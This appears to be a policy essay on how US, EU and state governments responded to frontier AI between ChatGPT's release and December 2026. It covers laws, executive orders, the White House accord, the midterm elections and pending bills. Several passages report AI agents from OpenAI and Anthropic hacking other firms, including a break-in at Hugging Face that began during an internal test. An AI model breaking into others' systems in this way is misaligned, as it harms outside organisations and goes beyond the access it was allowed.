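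With samples of that size, a 4-point rise is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, although the survey's broader measure of perceived threat also rose significantly. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about the trends. When they put the same questions to another online panel in 2024, support for the ban was 57% instead of 66%, a gap more than twice as large as the rise over the 17 months in which ChatGPT appeared.

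There was also other AI news between the two surveys besides ChatGPT. Blake Lemoine claimed in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, and in March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The AIMS question was also about sentience, which most proposed laws don't address. General concern about AI, as measured by Pew Research Center, rose much more, by about 15 points among both Democrats and Republicans between 2022 and 2023.

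### What governments did, and when

The table counts each response from ChatGPT's release, to the nearest month.

| Response | Date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearing with Sam Altman | 16 May 2023 | 6 |
| Pledges by seven AI companies at the White House | 21 July 2023 | 8 |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 11 |
| International summit at Bletchley Park, England | 1–2 November 2023 | 11 |
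| Political agreement on the EU AI Act | 9 December 2023 | 12 |
| AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| Its rules for general-purpose models begin to apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| California's governor signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 34 |
| New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | December 2025 | 37 |
| European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 44 |

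The first year's responses were fast but created few binding duties. At the hearing, Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The seven companies promised to let outsiders test their models before release and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not agree on any limits on AI.

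President Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers to tell the government about their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Senate held nine closed forums on AI in late 2023 and published a policy roadmap in May 2024, but Congress passed no law on frontier models, so the reporting requirement depended on the order.

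### Europe had a draft

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems according to their use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants, for example. This approach fit ChatGPT poorly because a general-purpose model has no single use. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the EU's member governments agreed on their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added specific duties for the models underlying such systems in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models that autumn, partly to protect European start-ups, and negotiators settled the dispute in a three-day session in December.

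The final AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. ChatGPT affected what the Act covered much more than whether it passed, since governments had already been working on it for 19 months when ChatGPT was released. The EU reached a deal 12 months after the release, but because of that head start, this is weak evidence of how fast it could write a law from scratch.

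Even with this head start, enforcement was slow. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies over them until a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. By August 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was more than 270 times GPT-4's. The duty to test models covers these newer systems too, but someone still has to check the tests, and Soares reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, had 38 people on its safety team.

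The AI Office acted quickly once it had the power to. It sent its first formal requests for information before the end of August, some of them about how companies secured and monitored their models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that by October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such cases.

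Meanwhile, in November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the older part of the law, the rules for high-risk uses, and initially tied the new dates to whether technical standards were ready. The resulting law, known as the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules would have applied. It moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, to December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the date for AI built into products to August 2028. The delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The duties that legislators added for these models after ChatGPT therefore became enforceable at least 16 months before the high-risk rules, which had been in the draft since 2021.

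The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate sexualised images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, effective from December 2026. Legislators added the ban after sexualised images of real people spread on X and the Commission opened an investigation into the company over its chatbot Grok in January 2026 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Legislators could act quickly because the scandal had identifiable victims, hardly anyone would defend the images, and a bill to amend the AI Act, intended mainly to postpone regulation, was already before Parliament.

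### The American reversal

In the United States, the response went into reverse before most of Europe's rules had begun to apply.

California came close to enacting the first strict American law on frontier models with SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers who neglected these duties if a disaster followed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the most expensive models even if their uses weren't risky, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

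On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump repealed Biden's executive order, which was less than 15 months old. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason through problems about as well as OpenAI's best public system. DeepSeek said the final training run of the model underlying R1 had cost less than $6 million. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

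As in 1957, people who saw the event as part of a race concluded that the country should go faster. After Sputnik, Congress created an agency and spent public money, but after DeepSeek, people used the race mainly to argue for leaving companies alone. They could also have concluded that if a capable model is cheap to build and anyone can download it, dangerous abilities may spread sooner than expected, and a rule that covers only very expensive models will miss some models that have them. Newsom had made much the same point four months earlier.

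In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said 50 sets of rules would slow American companies while China caught up. Republican governors objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, feared losing her state's protections for children and musicians. She negotiated a shorter ban, then withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That vote makes opposition look stronger than it was, because even the ban's chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted for removal once he had lost.

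### What explains it

Few voters had ever made AI a priority, so Trump could cancel the order and Newsom could veto the bill without much fear that voters would punish them. Falling attention explains little of the reversal, because attention was already low and general concern about AI did not fall much in either party before 2025. The disappointment over GPT-5 came in August 2025, after the veto, the repeal and the Senate vote.

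The change of government clearly explains the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised in July 2024, but it cannot explain the veto, which a Democrat issued before the presidential election. The proposed ban on state AI laws failed even though Republicans controlled Congress.

The idea of a race with China was influential, but DeepSeek's R1 model could not have caused the first two steps, because both came before R1 alarmed anyone. In the Senate, the race was also a weaker argument than protecting children, musicians and the powers of the states. The idea of a race seems to have affected the federal government's goals more than what Congress could pass.

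The type of response mattered at least as much. The US government had relied on pledges, which companies could drop, and an executive order, which the next president could revoke. The EU had passed a statute, so even governments that wanted lighter rules needed months of negotiation to postpone part of it.

### What survived in the states

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academic leaders what California should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, and its final version came out in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check the companies' claims, that the law protect whistleblowers and that governments collect reports of harm.

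The report also answered the argument for waiting by treating predictions and historical cases as evidence, along with observed harm. One case was the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988, supposedly to count the computers on the internet. It spread out of his control and infected 5–10% of those computers within a day. Researchers had known for years about the weaknesses it exploited, but policymakers dealt with individual incidents and left the internet's design unchanged. By the time the internet became commercial, the flaws were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the period for setting good early rules on AI might also be short.

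They chose cases in which regulation could have changed the outcome, so those cases can't show how often early rules are a mistake. Their evidence on AI itself was more direct. In the months since the veto, companies' own tests had shown growing risks from biological weapons, and one OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out the need for them.

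Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state (normally within 15 days), and protect employees who raise concerns. It dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its rules on liability for disasters, and Anthropic endorsed it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

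New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, including cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final version requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump's order could not repeal those laws, but he could use it to threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

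### Why states acted and Congress did not

Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests that people who lose in one institution will take the dispute to another, and campaigners had good reasons to choose California and New York. Democrats controlled the legislature and governorship in both states. Most bills need 60 votes in the U.S. Senate, so neither party could pass a federal AI law alone, and members of Congress also disagreed about whether such a law should replace state ones. These states' laws can still have national effects, because most leading American developers are based in California and few would want to give up the New York market.

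State legislators could also try again quickly. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, returned with SB 53 a few months after the veto. By then, Newsom had commissioned advice on what an acceptable law should contain. Kingdon's account explains this sequence better than a sudden public demand does. California's voters had mixed feelings about generative AI. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 of them, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48% were worried or pessimistic and 38% were optimistic or excited.

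There are 50 state legislatures and only one Congress, so a few state laws don't show that states in general respond better. If each legislature had an independent 4% chance of passing a frontier AI law, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did, and the expected number would be two. Legislators in most states introduced AI bills in 2024, hundreds in all, but by the end of 2025 only California and New York had enacted safety laws aimed specifically at frontier developers, and both did so only after their governors had obtained weaker versions.

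## AI policy in 2026, from the summer incidents to a new Congress

By early December 2026 the United States had a presidential order on frontier AI, a voluntary accord, a White House task force and many bills, but no federal statute. The main obstacle changed during the year. Senior officials had recognised the jump in AI capabilities by April but then disagreed about how to respond, and by September Congress had almost no working days left before an election.

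### An order called off, then signed

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos Preview. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that, after this alarm, Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have let the government vet the most powerful models. He called it off hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he didn't like the text and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

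Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks pressed Trump overnight to drop a draft executive order on AI, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump privately signed a nearly identical order. The main known change was a cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

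The June order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI systems' hacking ability. The National Security Agency would use the test to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers could then choose to give the government early access to them. The order, reproduced in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), describes this arrangement as a way to promote innovation as well as security. It rules out any mandatory licence, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI".

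Supporters and opponents of the order agreed that the models had improved but disagreed about what that improvement meant. Trump publicly cited the race with China. Because of that argument, reviewers lost two-thirds of their time, but the order was not abandoned.

The administration also went further than its own text. Although the president opposed licensing, for a few weeks his administration decided which models companies could release. In June it blocked the release of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over "national security concerns", and restored access several weeks later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*). OpenAI agreed to restrict a new model at the government's request.

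### From the break-in to the September recess

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to the break-in that gave it publicity. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

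On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The next day, Trump took a question about the break-in with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the room. "We're looking at controls," he said. He added that China had virtually no controls and that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that they came second. He accepted that the break-in had happened. Sam Altman met senators the same day about OpenAI's coming models and said the break-in came up "a little bit".

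The administration had already planned its next step. On 3 August an official said that the testing framework required by the June order was complete (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). Five weeks later the White House still had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies did not have to disclose the results of a review or even say whether they had taken part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The evidence from the reviews went only to the government, so the public had no chance to recognise or interpret it.

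In the second week of September, the pressure came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread on 8 September, and four days later Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed three steps:

- companies should let outside evaluators work inside them;
- the industry should coordinate how fast it advances;
- governments should cooperate across borders.

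He committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised to do the same, while Musk posted "Dario is right". The other two steps are harder for a company to take alone, because rivals who agree to limit output can break competition law and companies cannot sign treaties.

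Trump's "hoax" posts followed on Monday 14 September. Congress was in session that week, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found plenty of concern but no bill with enough support to pass. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working on one with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it. John Barrasso, his deputy, saw no solution ready for a vote, and mentioned the short timetable and other priorities. AI regulation still lacked salience among legislators, even though the subject dominated the news. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed it in depth at their weekly policy lunch, the day after the posts.

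On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) called the window for AI safety legislation before the midterms "essentially shut" in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but fails if any senator objects, for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. He thought no other AI bill could pass before the election, and probably not in the weeks after it either. The House then left Washington until November.

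The recess ended negotiations that had barely begun, but a few more weeks would probably not have produced a law. Republicans disagreed about whether Congress should act at all. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was unsure whether Democrats would support a bill, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

### How a hoax led to an accord

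Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

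1. Internal controls on what models can do during training and use, including safeguards against hacking, biological threats and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports.

The accord conflicts less with Trump's posts than it seems to, because it does not require him to accept either of the things he had rejected, the idea that AI would destroy humanity and the demand for new rules. It creates no legal duties (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), does not require companies to publish their audits (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*), and leaves the method of testing open (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). Trump also claimed in the posts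 that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, so his objection to new rules did not extend to all government control.

The meeting was also being planned before the accord looked like a change of mind. On 15 September, one day after the posts, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the companies could "self-police" and that he and Trump were summoning their leaders to the White House. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. With an election five weeks away and most voters in favour of caution, a signing ceremony also let Trump respond to their worry without asking Congress for anything. It is a plausible guess that this was one of his motives.

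Another explanation is that the summer's incidents had made Trump take the danger more seriously. His remark about controls in July and the block on Anthropic's models in June support this, as does the accord's specific request that companies prevent models from hacking other systems. But he told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the firms should police themselves. If he had become convinced that the danger was serious, he would more likely have asked for a way to enforce the promise.

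The European Central Bank had made a firmer demand of banks by the time of the accord, giving the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. It could do this because it already supervised those banks, whereas no American agency had comparable authority over the companies building the models.

### Talks with China and a task force

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If the talks led both countries to adopt matching limits on AI, they would remove the objection Trump raised in May and July, that any American restraint helps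 China. A dialogue alone doesn't remove it, and Trump kept promising not to hold the industry back.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). It began work on 16 October, starting a 120-day period that would end in mid-February 2027. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026)).

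The task force set the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January too. The deadlines make the pledges easier to check. A company faces no penalty for breaking the accord, but if it misses a deadline it will have to explain itself to officials who can put pressure on it in other ways.

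### The election of 3 November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By early December they had 260 of the 435 House seats, a total they last reached in 1993, and Republicans had 173. Runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December will decide the other two, and Republicans are favoured in both (CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*). In the Senate, Democrats won nine Republican-held seats, going from 47 to 56.

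AI mattered to many voters, as the exit poll showed, but it was not the main reason for the result. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes the Democrats' win to high prices, the war with Iran and concern over corruption. Their agenda for the first 100 days centres on the cost of living and on investigating the administration, with early votes on health care. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), however, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Both accounts of the agenda could be partly right, because committees can work on an AI bill while the full House votes on health care, but Senate debate time is limited.

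Some new members of Congress are particularly interested in AI policy. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat. So did William Lawrence of Michigan, who campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

### What the new majorities can and cannot do

From 3 January 2027, Democrats will choose which bills reach a vote, chair every committee and have the power to issue subpoenas. They can run committees and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. At present the companies can decline. A committee can subpoena documents about a past incident, but only a law can create a standing duty to report future ones.

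Democrats still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto, though fewer than before the election. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. With 56 seats, Democrats need at least four Republicans. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat agreed, that would require 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

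Before the election, Trump threatened to "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. On 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on health care, but two days later he said that working with Chuck Schumer would be very hard, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that only light regulation can survive a veto, and welcomes this. He may underrate Congress's ability to attach a provision to a bill that the president badly wants, such as the annual defence bill, so that Trump could block the provision only by vetoing the whole bill.

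The first AI statute after the summer's incidents may be a limit on chip exports, which is unrelated to those incidents. Huang admitted in November to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and lawmakers of both parties responded by pushing to add limits on chip sales to the defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson and the Democrats' House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported the idea. This fits the pattern Kingdon described, since the export bills were already written when the scandal broke.

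Democrats also have to agree on who writes the law. Jeffries had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming chairs lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. The choice of committee matters because committees tend to favour the departments they oversee, and the rival bills differ on whether Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy would be in charge.

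### The leading bills in early December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares the three most ambitious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes the Kill Switch Act and a testing bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

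| Bill | Sponsors | Main mechanism | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, liability for harm that models do to others | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | A licence before a company can release an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification, without binding federal safety standards | Revised without its original Republican co-author |
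| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Companies must be able to shut systems down, and the government can order them to | In a House committee since July |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | An Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | No floor vote as of mid-September |

SAFE goes furthest. It would let the government cap how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. It is also the only one of the three Commerce bills with a Republican sponsor. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the time horizons of AI systems kept doubling every 131 days, the rate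 METR gives, they would grow about eighteenfold in that time.

The narrower Kill Switch Act would take effect sooner. Homeland Security would have to write the rules within 90 days, and companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover a dangerous model that had no customers yet. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

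The bills have changed most since the summer in how they treat state laws. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft and was introduced in July, would still have stopped states from adding new duties on audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision preempts only state laws weaker than the federal one, and neither SAFE nor MONITOR preempts stronger ones. In five months, the sponsors of the main safety bills have moved a long way toward letting states set stricter rules, though Obernolte had not signed on to the change.

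### State laws of 2026

Two frontier AI laws of 2026, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813, might look like responses to the summer's incidents. SB 315 follows the model of SB 53 and mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. SB 813 relies instead on independent verification. In Senator Jerry McNerney's original proposal, private organisations approved by the state would have certified AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in court.

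Both bills are older than the break-in at Hugging Face. McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, about 17 months earlier. Illinois legislators almost certainly voted on SB 315 before July, even if the governor signed it afterwards, because they normally finish their main session at the end of May. The bill's number dates from the start of their two-year session in January 2025, but its text may be newer, because Illinois legislators often replace the whole text of an old bill.

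SB 813 is more plausibly linked to the incident. California's legislature sat until the end of August, and the governor had until 30 September to act on the last bills it passed, so the incident could have helped the bill through its final steps, though it did not prompt the proposal. Most state legislatures had ended their sessions by July and return in January, so the first state law conceived in response to the incident will probably come in 2027. Democrats will then hold 30 governorships and have full control of six more state governments than before.

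### How long the response took

The table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI took responsibility. The later dates show the fastest outcome that the rules allow, not a forecast.

| Response | Date | Days after 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to host outside evaluators | 12 September 2026 | 53 |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 70 |
| Latest date for signing SB 813 | 30 September 2026 | 71 |
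| Outside auditors due under the accord | 31 December 2026 | 163 |
| First day of the new Congress | 3 January 2027 | 166 |
| Kill Switch Act's rules due, if it became law on 31 December | 31 March 2027 | 253 |
| Most SAFE AI Act duties begin, if it became law on 3 January | 3 July 2028 | 713 |

The old Congress is still sitting and could pass a federal statute before January. That would be within five months of the incident, faster than the response to Sputnik. But Kennedy's scepticism about the remaining weeks looks sound, because the people who could not agree in September are still in charge. Even if the SAFE AI Act were signed on the new Congress's first day, which is impossible, most of its duties would not take effect until almost two years after the incident.

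### A window missed, or a wider one

The argument that Congress missed its best chance to act is mostly about September. Public attention was at its highest, the heads of rival companies were asking for restraint, and bipartisan bills already existed, but the House went home. The president filled the gap with a pledge, and when Congress returned to AI in early December, its most heated hearings were about Huang. If Downs is right about how public attention fades, by spring voters may care more about the cost of regulation than about the July incidents involving AI agents.

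On the other reading, a law rushed through Congress in September might well have been weaker than the state laws it displaced. The most prominent safety bill at the time would have blocked new state duties on developers, and Republican leaders preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Baumgartner and Jones's work suggests that a weak law could have lasted for years. Since then, both the bills and the people who set the agenda have changed. Lau and colleagues also describe a new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, that plans to investigate AI incidents as they happen and help write legislation.

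The election has clearly created more opportunity for investigations. It also removed one of three obstacles to a binding rule, since Republican leaders will lose the power to keep a bill off the floor, but the filibuster and the veto remain. The National Law Review expects comprehensive legislation to stay out of reach unless there is a major AI incident, though it thinks a heavy defeat might make Republicans reconsider. A bill would need only four Republican senators to overcome the filibuster. Trump's signature would be harder to get, and nothing he did in 2026 shows that he would accept a legal duty on AI companies.

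The easiest test of which reading is right would be whether Congress passes mandatory incident reporting. California already requires it, the Kill Switch Act and Trahan's revision both include it, Cantwell has called for it, and Trump's task force has told companies to report. If the new Congress can't pass a reporting requirement in its first year despite this much agreement, it is unlikely to pass a licensing system.
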